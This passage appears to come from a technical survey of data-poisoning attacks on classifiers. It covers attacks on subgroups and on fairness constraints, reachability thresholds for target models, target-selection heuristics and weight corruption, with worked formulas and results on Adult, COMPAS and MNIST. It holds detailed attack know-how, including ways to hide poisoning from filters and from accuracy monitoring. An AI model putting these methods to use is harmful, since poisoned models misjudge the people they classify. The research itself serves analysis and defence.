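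The 1,430 synthetic datasets were two-dimensional and varied in the distance between classes and in label noise. Where the classes overlapped, nearly every group could be attacked with few poison points. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, the hardest of four example groups to attack required 70 poison points, a ratio of 0.035 to the size of the dataset. Where the classes were well separated, groups differed much more, with ratios from about 0.05 to 0.36 in a similar set of examples. A dataset that is easy to classify is therefore harder to poison on average, but the difficulty varies widely between groups.

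Rose and colleagues then tested four possible explanations for those differences. The first three were the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on the group, and its loss on the group. The fourth was the extra loss, on the whole clean dataset, of a target model that misclassifies at least half of the group. Only the fourth correlated strongly with difficulty, both in the synthetic data and on Adult.

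The ten-member group in the toy example shows why the other three can fail. With the second input, making the model wrong about the group takes 23 copies. Without that input, any model that gets the ten members wrong gets all 100 points wrong, and the attack takes 101 copies. The group's size, clean accuracy and clean loss are the same in both cases, but a model can be wrong about the group and still right about everyone else only with the second input.

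A strong correlation is roughly what the theory predicts, because the extra loss on clean data is the main term in the numerator of both the convergence bound and the lower bound. Rose and colleagues also calculated this loss from the same kind of target models that guided their attacks. The correlation is still useful to a defender, who has the training data and can compute such targets for every group of interest without running an attack.

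A description in ordinary terms would be more useful still, but it was difficult to produce. On the Adult dataset, Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 groups of low-income people who shared up to three attributes. The clean model already misclassified at least half the members of 1,602 groups, which left 2,736 to attack. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, those whose description also fitted many high-income people were generally easier to attack. In the toy example, the attacker needs one fewer copy for each additional clean point that looks like a group member but is labeled +1.

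The share of high-income people doesn't fully explain a group's difficulty, since groups with similar shares still varied widely. Among women in clerical jobs, the group recorded as "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07 (roughly 1,100 poison points), while the group recorded as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02 (roughly 310). The two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified them equally well.

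All of these difficulties are upper estimates, since a better attack might need fewer points. Rose and colleagues found that in most cases the number of points used was close to the lower bound for at least one of the targets they tried. They conclude that better targets would reduce the number of points needed more than a better method of reaching them would. In one synthetic example, the online attack on the same group needed 87 points with a target that fitted the clean data well and 647 with one that didn't.

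### Filters and small groups

A group attack barely changes overall accuracy, so a defender who monitors only that may miss it. Filters that look for unusual training points have mixed results. Jagielski and colleagues tested two of them on four UTKFace clusters, with two mislabelled points per group member. TRIM, which repeatedly removes the points with the highest loss, reduced the damage to the first cluster from 48% to nothing, but the damage to the fourth rose from 24% to 26%. SEVER, which removes points that distort the gradients, left 17–18% damage on all four. In another test, a third method, activation clustering, found every poison point, but it discarded about a quarter of the training data to do so, and the damage to the group fell only from 22% to 19%.

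Suppose the data consist of $k$ separate groups and a learner chooses each group's label using only that group's data. The smallest group contains at most $n/k$ of the $n$ training points. By adding as many mislabelled points as that group contains, an attacker can make the true and false labels look equally well supported. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this attack leaves the learner with less than an even chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data. The limit of $n/k$ falls as the number of groups grows, so more diverse data can be attacked with fewer points.

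The result applies to methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, but not to a low-dimensional linear model that has to use one boundary for everyone. It also assumes that nobody checks the data by hand. A carefully labelled validation set could expose the attack if it includes enough members of the group and the defender thinks to check the results for that group. Model-targeted poison may be easier to filter than copies with flipped labels, because the copies have the features of real group members, while the online attack selects extreme points.

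### When unequal treatment is the harm

A higher error rate doesn't always disadvantage a group. The attacks on Adult made the model classify low-income people as high-income, which could help them get a loan. Fairness measures account for this by treating one prediction as favourable and comparing how often each group receives it.

Let $\hat Y = 1$ be the favourable prediction, $Y$ the true label and $G$ the group, either unprivileged ($u$) or privileged ($p$). Demographic parity requires both groups to receive the favourable prediction equally often:

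$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = u) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = p)$$

Equalised odds takes the true label into account:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, G = u) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, G = p)\quad\text{for both values of } y$$

Equalised odds requires qualified people to have the same chance of a positive prediction in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for qualified people. If a larger share of one group is qualified, a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity.

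An attack on one subgroup can widen gaps between groups as a side effect. Jagielski and colleagues reduced accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7% on the Adult dataset. Other attackers have tried to widen the gaps directly.

### Maximising disparity directly

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapted the gradient ascent that Biggio and colleagues had used against SVMs. They kept the two-level problem and replaced the attacker's measure of harm with

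$$\sum_{i \in u} \ell(\theta; x_i, +1) \;+\; \frac{n_u}{n_p}\sum_{j \in p} \ell(\theta; x_j, -1)$$

where $n_u$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of unprivileged and privileged people in the attacker's validation set. The true labels don't appear. The first sum is large when the model denies unprivileged people the favourable prediction, and the second is large when it gives that prediction to privileged people. The fraction gives both groups the same total weight. As in the earlier attack, the search starts from clean points with flipped labels.

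Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida that records who was arrested again within two years. On both, it widened the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds, with a moderate effect on accuracy. A standard attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. On COMPAS, poisoning caused more people in the unprivileged group to wrongly receive the unfavourable prediction, and more in the privileged group to wrongly receive the favourable one. On the synthetic data, wrongly unfavourable predictions fell in the unprivileged group, but the gap still widened because the privileged group gained more.

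The attack also worked when Solans and colleagues optimised the poison on a substitute model trained on similar data. On COMPAS, this version became erratic above about 20% poison and sometimes cut accuracy sharply, which would make the attack easier to notice. Poison designed for logistic regression transferred well to SVMs and naive Bayes classifiers, and less well to decision trees and random forests.

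Solans and colleagues want to preserve accuracy, but their formula has no term for it. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) presents two more attacks and compares them with the Solans attack on three real datasets. One, an influence attack, has an adjustable parameter in its loss function that sets the balance between damaging fairness and damaging accuracy.

These attacks are objective-driven, as is the one in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) by Chang, Nguyen and colleagues. The victim in this paper, however, minimises its training loss subject to a limit on unfairness. Chang and colleagues add poison points one at a time with an online gradient method, and they prove a performance guarantee for it.

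### A target model for a fair learner

Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, returned to a fixed target. The learner under attack looks for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity exactly. The classifier doesn't use group membership as an input, but the learner needs it to check the constraint. The attacker can flip labels, recorded group memberships or both, but can't add points or change features. The attacker tries to make the target the learner's only solution while changing the records of as small a share of the population as possible.

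The target must look fair on the altered data, since the learner rejects any model that doesn't. This gives a lower bound on the cost. Among people with a positive label, let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of the population that belong to the first group and that the target rejects and accepts, respectively, and let $r$ and $s$ be the same for the second group. The attacker must change at least

$$C = \frac{|ps - qr|}{\max(p+r,\; q+s)}$$

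of the population. The formula also works with numbers of people. Suppose that 50 qualified people in each group apply for a loan, and the target accepts 30 from the first group and 40 from the second. Then $C = |20\times 40 - 30\times 10|/70$, or about 7.1. An attacker who records seven of the rejected people from the first group as members of the second gets very close to equality. The target now accepts 30 of 43 people in the first group and 40 of 57 in the second, or about 70% of each. Its decisions are exactly the same as before.

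Jo and colleagues also show that $C$ is proportional to the target's unfairness and to the number of qualified people in whichever group has fewer of them. An attacker therefore has to change fewer records to hide a given gap when that number is smaller.

A target that looks fair may still lose to another fair model with fewer errors. In most cases there are infinitely many fair linear classifiers, so this is a real obstacle. Jo and colleagues get around it with an attack in two stages. First the attacker flips labels until the target has the fewest errors of any model, fair or not. Then the attacker flips group memberships until it also looks fair. The second stage can't undo the first, because no model's errors depend on recorded membership. With $D$ as the original data, $\tilde D$ as the data after the first stage and $d(D, \tilde D)$ as the share of the population changed, the minimum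 cost $d^*$ satisfies

$$C(D) \;\le\; d^* \;\le\; \inf_{\tilde D}\big[\,d(D,\tilde D) + C(\tilde D)\,\big]$$

The infimum is taken over all datasets on which the target is the only model with the fewest errors. If the clean data is already such a dataset, the first stage requires no poisoning and the two bounds are equal. The bounds therefore give the exact amount of poisoning an attacker needs to cancel the fairness constraint and get the model that an ordinary learner would have produced. For other targets, the bounds can be far apart. If the target is the fair model that the learner would choose anyway, no poisoning is needed, but the upper bound is usually positive.

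The theorem concerns whole populations and a learner with unlimited computing power. Jo and colleagues tested the second stage on a synthetic dataset of 6,000 points, changing 3.2% of the records. The target was an ordinary logistic regression with an accuracy of 0.88 and a fairness gap of 0.19. The fairness gap is the largest difference between one group's acceptance rate among the qualified and the overall rate. They attacked three fair learners. The first uses standard fairness constraints, Err-Tol adjusts its constraints for a known amount of corruption, and FR-Train has access to a clean validation set. Each cell gives accuracy, then the fairness gap.

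| Attack | Standard constraints | Err-Tol | FR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79, 0.05 | 0.81, 0.06 | 0.79, 0.03 |
| Random flips of group membership | 0.79, 0.06 | 0.87, 0.18 | 0.81, 0.04 |
| Points added by Chang and colleagues' method | 0.78, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.02 |
| Chosen flips of group membership | 0.85, 0.14 | 0.88, 0.19 | 0.82, 0.08 |

The chosen flips increase accuracy on all three learners because they remove the effect of a constraint that was lowering it. A defender who monitors accuracy would see an improvement. Err-Tol ends up with the target's accuracy and gap, but random flips do almost as well, so this is weak evidence of the attack's quality. Err-Tol handles corruption by allowing a larger gap in its training data, which seems to be enough to permit the unfair model again. The results for the other two learners are better evidence that choosing the flips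 carefully matters.

### Whether fair learners are easier to poison

Fairness constraints make a learner easier to attack in one respect, because a fair learner has to rely on records of group membership, which an attacker can flip. Flipping any number of these records doesn't change the model produced by an ordinary learner that doesn't use group membership.

According to Jo and colleagues, Chang and colleagues found more broadly that constrained learners lost more accuracy and more fairness under attack than unconstrained ones, and could end up less fair than a learner with no constraint. Jo and colleagues' own comparison doesn't show this effect. In it, Chang and colleagues' method left all three fair learners with a smaller gap than they had on clean data and lowered their accuracy by one to three percentage points. The comparison covers only one synthetic dataset and one small dose of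 poison, so it doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that the effect depends on the data or the amount of poison.

The membership flips also have a limited effect. The worst gap in the table is 0.19, the same as for an ordinary logistic regression trained on clean data. The attack removes the constraint's protection but doesn't leave anyone worse off than they would be under a learner without the constraint.

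For a target that is worse than the ordinary model, the two-stage attack requires more poisoning against a fair learner than against an ordinary one, because the attacker has to flip the same labels and then hide any remaining gap. An attack that needs less poisoning may exist, since the upper bound isn't tight for such targets. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a fair learner is easier to steer towards them than an ordinary learner.

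## Target models that no small poison set can reach, 2023

The bounds of Jo and colleagues apply to attackers who rewrite group records and labels. For attackers who add points, Suya and colleagues' loss-difference bound gives the minimum number of points needed, but it depends on the largest loss gap between two models, which is hard to compute for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues found a limit that depends only on gradients at the target model and has a short formula for linear models.

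### When the gradients can cancel

As before, $g_c$ is the average clean gradient at the target model $\theta_p$. With $g_p$ as the average gradient of the poison points there, the target is reachable at a poison ratio $\epsilon$ if some admissible poison set satisfies

$$g_c + \epsilon\, g_p = 0$$

This is the equation from the two-step attack, divided by the number of clean points. Lu and colleagues treat the poison as a distribution rather than a list of points, so it can include fractional copies of a point.

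The condition also has a geometric form. Take the gradient of every admissible poison point, together with all weighted averages of those gradients. These vectors fill a convex set, $G$. The average gradient over the mixed data is

$$\frac{g_c + \epsilon\, g_p}{1+\epsilon}$$

which lies on the straight line between $g_c$ and $g_p$. The mixed gradients that an attacker can achieve therefore form a smaller copy of $G$, shrunk towards $g_c$. With no poison, the copy is the single point $g_c$, and it expands towards the whole of $G$ as the ratio grows. The target is reachable exactly when this copy contains zero.

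As long as the attacker may also use the clean points as poison, the copy keeps every vector it contains as it expands. A target reachable at one ratio is therefore reachable at every higher ratio, so each target has a single cutoff, its reachability threshold. If $G$ doesn't contain zero, no amount of poison will produce the target.

The model for the toy dataset has one weight, so these sets are intervals. With the logistic loss, no regulariser and inputs between −1 and 1, the clean gradient at the target $w = -0.5$ is −0.622, and a poison point can contribute a gradient from −0.622 to 0.378. At a ratio of 1, the mixed gradients run from −0.622 to −0.122, which excludes zero. The upper end reaches zero at a ratio of 1.65, which matches the 165 copies found earlier.

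### Why least squares has no threshold and logistic loss does

In least-squares regression, the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label. If the attacker can choose any label, a single point can contribute a gradient of any size. On the toy dataset, the 100 clean points contribute a total gradient of −150 at the target, $w = -0.5$. One poison point with input 1 and label −150.5 contributes +150, which cancels the clean gradient and produces the target exactly. Lu and colleagues show more generally that every target is reachable at any ratio above zero.

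If labels must be 1 or −1, as in classification, a poison point can contribute at most 0.5 at this target, however large its input is. The attacker then needs 300 points.

The logistic loss limits the attacker in the same way. For a point with margin $t$ under the target model, the inner product of the target and the point's gradient is

$$\theta_p^\top \nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

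This can be as large as the attacker likes in the positive direction, but it never falls below about −0.2785, the value at a margin of about 1.28. A poison point with a larger margin fits the target so well that its gradient nearly disappears. If $\theta_p^\top g_c$ is positive, the poison has to cancel it with negative contributions of at most 0.2785 each. The threshold is therefore

$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\theta_p^\top g_c}{0.2785},\; 0\right\}$$

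The constant is the value of the Lambert W function, the inverse of $x e^x$, at $1/e$.

The formula sets a condition on only one number, but in a model with many weights, every entry of the gradient must cancel. This condition is still sufficient if the attacker can use any input, because the attacker can place all the poison along the direction of $g_c$. The gradients of such points are multiples of $g_c$, so the attacker only has to find the right multiple.

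The inner product $\theta_p^\top g_c$ is the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the target's weights grow in proportion. The threshold is positive only if shrinking the weights in proportion would lower the clean loss. If shrinking them would raise it, any positive amount of poison is enough, although the inputs must become very large as the number of poison points falls.

The constant depends on the loss. For the hinge loss it is 1, so on the toy dataset the target −0.5 takes 50 poison points when inputs have no limit, or 54 with the regulariser used earlier. The figure of 54 agrees with the loss-difference bound. Lu and colleagues also construct a smooth loss that is flat for every positive margin. With this loss, a target that misclassifies any clean point with a nonzero margin is unreachable at any ratio, because no poison point can push in the required direction. This loss wouldn't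 make a useful defence, since a model with all weights at zero has the lowest possible loss.

### Same predictions, different thresholds

The targets $w = -0.5$ and $w = -0.1$ both misclassify every clean point in the toy dataset. With the logistic loss and no limit on the size of the inputs, reaching the first takes 112 poison points and reaching the second takes 19. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the numbers rise to 165 and 111. The table also includes a larger target and two intermediate limits.

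| Target weight | Inputs up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 272 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| −0.5 | 165 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| −0.1 | 111 | 59 | 28 | 19 |

Moving the target from −0.5 to −0.1 reduces the total pull of the clean data only from about 62 to 52. The attacker needs fewer poison points mainly because each one can contribute a larger gradient. A mislabelled point is most effective when its margin under the target is 1.28, which requires an input of about 2.6 at −0.5 and 12.8 at −0.1. At those inputs, each point contributes a gradient of 0.56 and 2.8, respectively. An input limit of 5 therefore has no effect at −0.5 but raises the number of poison points needed at −0.1 from 19 to 28.

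Without an input limit, the attacker can keep shrinking the target until one point is enough, as with the hinge loss. With inputs up to size $B$, reaching any negative weight takes more than $100/B$ poison points, so the attacker always needs at least 101 when $B = 1$. The target's accuracy does not affect this minimum.

A high threshold therefore protects a particular set of weights but not their predictions. For a linear model without an intercept, scaling any target's weights toward zero also brings its threshold to zero, without moving its decision boundary.

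Lu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three clean points: inputs 1 and −1 labelled positive, and input 0 labelled negative. The clean logistic model has a weight of zero and an intercept of $\ln 2$, so it predicts positive everywhere. A target model with double that intercept makes the same predictions but has a threshold of about two-thirds. Their attack on this target failed at a poisoning ratio of 0.52 with every learning rate they tried. Dividing the target's parameters by 1.1 lowered the threshold to about 0.51, and the attack then succeeded immediately.

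In ordinary training, a target made by halving every parameter of the clean model requires a poisoning ratio of at least 0.14. The formula implies that any positive amount of poison is enough, because it treats the constant 1 that carries the intercept as an input the attacker can change. Ordinary training fixes that constant, so the formula's threshold is still a valid lower limit but no longer the exact requirement.

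Scale also matters on real data. Lu and colleagues attacked a ten-class logistic regression on MNIST, first with one target and then with the same target at half its weights. Halving the weights lowered the reported threshold from 1.15 to 0.54 and, at a poison ratio of 0.03, increased the loss in test accuracy from 23 to 44 percentage points. At a ratio of 1, the attack with the halved target lowered accuracy by 80 points, while the target itself would lower it by 71, so the induced model was not the target even though the ratio was well above the reported threshold.

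The constant 0.2785 had appeared earlier in machine teaching, where there are no clean data to outweigh. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, calculated the smallest training set that makes a regularised learner return an exact model $\theta^*$. For logistic regression without an intercept, trained on the summed loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the number is

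$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^*\|^2}{0.2785} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The formula is the reachability threshold with the regulariser's gradient, $\lambda\theta^*$, in place of the clean data's gradient. For SVMs the constant is again 1, and regularised least squares needs only one example. Liu and Zhu also show that a single example is enough to teach a logistic regression or an SVM the correct decision boundary if the exact weights don't matter.

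### Breakdown points

Robust statistics has a related measure, the breakdown point. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives Donoho and Huber's 1983 definition of it as the smallest share of arbitrary values that can move an estimate infinitely far when added to a sample. Least-squares regression has a breakdown point of zero, since one added point can make the weights as large as the attacker wants. Lu and colleagues' more specific result shows that a vanishing amount of poison can also produce any chosen weights.

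Logistic regression breaks down in the opposite direction, with its weights shrinking toward zero. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that a fixed number of added outliers cannot push the weights to infinity if no linear boundary separates the clean classes. But with $p$ parameters, including the intercept, $2(p-1)$ outliers can bring every weight except the intercept as close to zero as the attacker wants.

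The reachability threshold is consistent with both results. When the clean classes overlap, every model with large weights makes some confident errors. The threshold therefore grows with the weights, and a fixed number of poison points can't reach a model whose weights are large enough. The threshold is almost zero when the weights are close to zero.

Croux and colleagues added a single outlier to 39 medical observations with two input variables. As they moved the outlier further out on the wrong side, both weights fell from about 5 towards zero, and the share of observations that the model classified correctly came close to 50%, no better than guessing. They point out that this breakdown is harder to detect than exploding weights, because the standard errors do not explode.

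Attackers rarely need to shift an estimate infinitely far. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) instead considers a shift of a chosen size, along with the reverse problem of how far an estimate can move when an attacker alters a given number of points. This is closer to reachability, but it allows a shift in any direction, and reaching a target model requires a specific one.

### The OR dataset

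Lu and colleagues tested the formula on a two-dimensional dataset of four points, each repeated 50 times with a little random noise. The labels follow the logical OR function, and a logistic regression trained on the clean data classifies every point correctly. The researchers chose a grid of target models that misclassify every point, calculated the threshold for each, and attacked at different poisoning ratios. The attack, gradient canceling, adjusts the poison points to shrink the total gradient at the target.

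Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when the ratio reached the threshold. The leftover gradient at the target also dropped sharply at that point. Results on a ten-dimensional synthetic dataset and on MNIST 1–7 were similar but fit the threshold less closely, which Lu and colleagues attribute mainly to the harder optimisation.

The theorem predicts the change in the leftover gradient but not the sudden loss of accuracy, because a model can make the target's errors without having the target's weights. On the toy dataset with unlimited inputs, reaching the target −0.5 takes 112 poison points, but 40 of the same points are enough to misclassify every clean point. The OR experiment confirms the formula for exact targets, but it doesn't show that accuracy is safe below the threshold in general.

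### More than two classes

A classifier with $c$ classes has a weight vector for each class and gives every input $c$ scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the labelled class. Lu and colleagues again take the inner product of all the target's weights with the gradient. The most useful poison point is one whose labelled class leads all the others by the same amount, and it gives the condition

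$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \max\left\{\frac{\langle \Theta_p, G_c\rangle}{k_c},\; 0\right\}$$

Here $\Theta_p$ is the target's weight matrix and $G_c$ is the average clean gradient, also a matrix. The constant $k_c$ is the Lambert W function at $(c-1)/e$, which is 0.28 for two classes, about 1.1 for ten and about 3.1 for 200. Each poison point can cancel more with more classes, so the limit is weaker.

For more than two classes, this condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, because it constrains only one number and the rest of the matrix may not cancel. Each poison point contributes a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The attacker therefore needs at least as many distinct points as the rank of $G_c$, which can be as high as nine with ten classes. Koh and colleagues' two-point theorem covers only binary models.

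In their multiclass experiments, Lu and colleagues report thresholds that use the two-class constant, because they found it a better guide to when attacks succeed. The proven limits are about four times lower for ten classes and 11 times lower for 200. The MNIST threshold of 1.15, for example, corresponds to a proven limit of about 0.29, so the proof does not rule out a successful attack between those two values.

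### Neural networks

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. Fixing the target model also fixes the earlier layers' weights, so the multiclass condition applies to the last layer. If the last layer's gradient can't cancel at a given ratio, the whole network's gradient can't either.

In a neural network, the same poison points must cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers as well as the last layer's. The attacker also has less freedom than in a linear model, where they can choose an input along the direction of the clean gradient. In a neural network, there may be no image that gives the last layer the features it would need.

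Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use the condition to estimate how hard it is to change a network's prediction for one test image. They take a single gradient step from the clean model, just large enough to make it assign the image to a chosen wrong class, and calculate the threshold for the resulting weights. This requires no attack, and they report that it helps to predict which wrong class is easiest to induce. However, the threshold is a lower limit only for those weights. Another network that makes the same mistake might have a lower threshold, so the measure can be used to rank images by difficulty, but not to certify that any of them is safe.

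Even a total gradient of zero doesn't guarantee that training will produce the target. Because a neural network's loss isn't convex, the target might be a maximum, or a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The toy model's weight $w$ can be replaced with a product of two weights, $uv$, as in a network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. The gradient at $u = v = 0$ is then zero for any dataset, so this target counts as reachable with no poison. But it is a saddle point on the clean data, and training from almost any other starting point ends up somewhere else. Lu and colleagues mention that the definition could include requirements on curvature or stability, which would exclude such targets.

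A target can also be a local minimum that training never reaches because the starting weights lead to a different one. Conversely, training that stops before the gradient reaches zero may end at a model whose threshold is above the poison ratio. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only models where the gradient is exactly zero.

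## Choosing a damaging target, 2018 to 2025

The convergence proof and the reachability threshold both take the target model as given. Neither provides a way to find one, although the choice strongly affects how much poison an attack needs. To get a target, attackers have mostly either trained a model on deliberately mislabelled data or changed the clean model's weights directly.

### Training on flipped labels

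Koh and colleagues wanted targets that misclassify many test points but still fit the clean data well enough for a small amount of poison to produce them. They generated candidates in four steps:

1. Train the clean model.
2. Collect the test points on which its loss is above some threshold.
3. Flip the labels of these points, copy each one several times, and add the copies to the clean data.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset and use it as a candidate target.

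Points with a high loss are the cheapest to flip. If the clean model gets a point wrong, it already predicts the flipped label, so fitting the flipped copy requires little change elsewhere. An inequality makes this more precise. Let $D_f$ be the flipped copies, $\theta_c$ the clean model and $\bar L$ the average loss. Leaving out the regulariser, the target $\theta_p$ has the lowest possible loss on $D_c$ and $D_f$ together, so its total can't exceed the clean model's total. Since losses are never negative, it follows that

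$$\bar L(\theta_p; D_c) \;\le\; \bar L(\theta_c; D_c) + \frac{|D_f|}{|D_c|}\,\bar L(\theta_c; D_f)$$

The last term is small if there are few flipped copies and the clean model already fits them.

However, flipped copies that the clean model fits too well have no effect. With the hinge loss, a point's loss and its flipped copy's loss add up to 2 whenever the margin is between −1 and 1. If a point has a loss of 1.5, its copy has a loss of 0.5 and still affects the weights. If the point's loss is above 2, its copy has zero loss and contributes nothing at the clean model. The useful points are therefore close to the decision boundary, and to do more damage the attacker has to lower the threshold and flip points that the clean model classifies correctly.

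The paper describes the selection in two ways. The pseudocode selects points whose original label has a high loss, which fits the argument above, but the account of the experiments refers to points whose flipped label has a high loss, which are the points the clean model fits best. Suya and colleagues, who reused the heuristic, describe it as the pseudocode does, but with points from the training set.

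For the Enron spam dataset, Koh and colleagues made 99 candidate targets by combining 11 loss thresholds with nine copy counts from 1 to 33. They discarded any candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48. For the IMDB film reviews, which take longer to attack, they kept 18. They then ran the KKT attack on every remaining candidate, trying seven ways to split the poison between the classes, and chose the candidate whose poison did the most damage.

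The search takes its flipped points from the same test set that measures the damage, so the reported errors may be somewhat higher than the errors on new data. It also ignores the victim's filter, and Koh and colleagues warn that it could produce targets that no poison can achieve under a more sophisticated defence.

Flipping labels does have one practical advantage. The flipped copies are a poison set that produces the target, so if they are admissible, the attacker knows that the target is reachable and has an upper limit on the number of poison points needed. On the toy dataset, with the hinge loss and $\lambda = 0.1$, every point has the same loss, so the heuristic has to flip all 100. Two flipped copies of each point, 200 poison points in total, produce the target $w = -1$. The gradient condition shows that 123 are enough.

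The reduction in poisoning points can be larger on real data. On MNIST 1–7, Suya and colleagues compared the number of flipped copies with the number of points their online attack needed for the same SVM targets.

| Intended error | Flipped copies | Online attack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,510 | 1,737 | 73% |
| 10% | 8,648 | 5,458 | 37% |
| 15% | 10,825 | 6,192 | 43% |

The comparison slightly favours the online attack, because it stops just short of the target and causes a little less error. Even so, the flipped copies are an inefficient way to attack, and their main use is to find a model worth targeting.

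### Choosing new points after each retraining

The original heuristic ranks points by their loss on the clean model and keeps that ranking throughout. Suya and colleagues changed one step. They update the model used to compute the losses as they try different thresholds and numbers of copies. This probably helps because the boundary moves as the model changes, so points far from the original boundary may be close to the new one.

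The aim was to lower the target model's loss on the clean data, because a lower loss reduces the number of poisoning points in the convergence bound. The adaptive heuristic reduced this loss for all three SVM targets on MNIST 1–7. The table gives the total clean loss and the number of poisoning points the online attack needed to bring the trained model within a loss-based distance of 0.1 from the target.

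| Intended error | Heuristic | Actual error | Clean loss | Poison points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | 6.0% | 2,255 | 2,170 |
| | Adaptive | 5.1% | 1,767 | 1,340 |
| 10% | Original | 11.2% | 4,941 | 5,810 |
| | Adaptive | 11.1% | 3,233 | 2,432 |
| 15% | Original | 16.7% | 5,428 | 6,762 |
| | Adaptive | 15.5% | 4,642 | 3,206 |

The 10% targets give the fairest comparison, because their errors are almost equal. In that pair, the adaptive target has a 35% lower clean loss and needs 58% fewer points. In the other two pairs, the adaptive target is also slightly less damaging, which could partly explain why it needs fewer points.

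The number of poison points a target needs depends on more than its clean loss. The two 15% targets differ by just 14% in clean loss, but one needs less than half as many poison points as the other. The lower bound may explain why. It divides the loss difference by the most that a single poison point can contribute, so a target can need fewer points because it fits the clean data well or because each point has a larger effect.

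The same paper also reports lower counts elsewhere, 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points, for what appear to be the same original targets and stopping distance. It doesn't explain the difference. With the lower counts, the adaptive heuristic would still save 23%, 55% and 48%, but the improvement is much smaller for the 5% target.

### The same attack with a better target

The choice of target can determine whether a model-targeted attack beats an objective-driven one. Suya and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST 1–7, using an adaptive target with 15% error. At a poison ratio of 0.15, the online model-targeted attack raised the SVM's error to 11.4%, while the min-max attack raised it to 6.1%. On logistic regression, the online attack reached 10.9% error at the same ratio and 16.9% at 0.30, compared with 2.4% and 4.3% for a gradient attack without a target.

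With the original 15% target, the online attack would probably have raised the SVM's error less than the min-max attack did, because it had reached only 2.7% even at a ratio of 0.29. The online attack found poison points the same way with both targets, so most of its advantage over the min-max attack seems to come from the target.

Suya and colleagues report that targets with a low clean loss and a higher error than the attacker wants often require fewer points than targets with exactly the desired error. An attacker who wants 10% error might therefore aim at a 15% model and stop early, provided that model's clean loss is low. The adaptive 15% target has a lower clean loss than the original 10% target, despite making more errors, and needs 45% fewer points. The original 15% target had no such advantage.

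The same approach is harder to use against a single group, because no target can get more than 100% of the group wrong. For the Adult dataset, Suya and colleagues instead chose targets that were more confidently wrong about the group but still had a fairly low loss on all the clean data. They ran the online attack until accuracy on the group reached zero, which took between 1,179 and 1,649 poisoning points. Using the same number of randomly chosen group members with flipped labels left accuracy on the group between 3% and 31%.

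Label flipping came fairly close in some of these tests. Suya and colleagues suggest that optimising the poison's features gains little on the Adult dataset because 53 of its 57 features are binary. They ran label flipping with the same number of poison points as their own successful attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how many more points label flipping would need.

These are rules of thumb for two kinds of linear model, and Suya and colleagues left a systematic search for targets to future work. When they compared complete attacks, they used adaptive targets for the online attack and original targets for the KKT attack, so the online attack's faster rise in error could come from the target, the method or both.

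### Overwriting the weights

Flipping labels always produces a model that some dataset can teach. Parameter corruption changes the weights directly, so the resulting model may not be learnable from any dataset. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* to study how well networks tolerate errors in their stored weights, for example in hardware that runs under difficult conditions. They also proposed a training method that makes networks more resistant to such errors, and warned that an attacker could use their technique to tamper with a commercial model.

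Their gradient-based version looks for a small change to the weights that greatly increases the loss. If $\beta$ is the budget, the problem is roughly

$$\max_\theta\; \bar L(\theta; D_c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta - \theta_c\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_c\|$$

A budget of 0.5 allows a change half as large as the clean weight vector. The change requires no poison points or retraining, so anyone who can write to the model's memory could apply it directly. Lu and colleagues instead used the corrupted model as a target for data poisoning.

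On MNIST, they measured the following test accuracies after corruption:

| Model | Clean | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 69.8% | 21.5% |
| Three-layer network | 98.0% | 76.5% | 31.1% |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 73.2% | 13.0% |

Logistic regression loses 22.55 percentage points of accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and 70.87 at a budget of 1. For the two networks, the accuracies imply losses of 21.5 and 25.9 points at the smaller budget, but the paper gives 20.0 and 24.8. The paper's figures match the drop measured from the networks' accuracy after a separate poisoning attack, so they probably use the wrong baseline.

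The direction of a change in the weights matters much more than its size. TGDA, an earlier objective-driven attack, moved the logistic regression's weights by 2.45 times their original size but lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points at a poison ratio of 0.03. Corruption with a budget of 1 moved them less than half as far and did about 25 times as much damage. This comparison led Lu and colleagues to ask whether existing poisoning attacks were badly optimised or whether poisoning could not produce some damaging weights at all.

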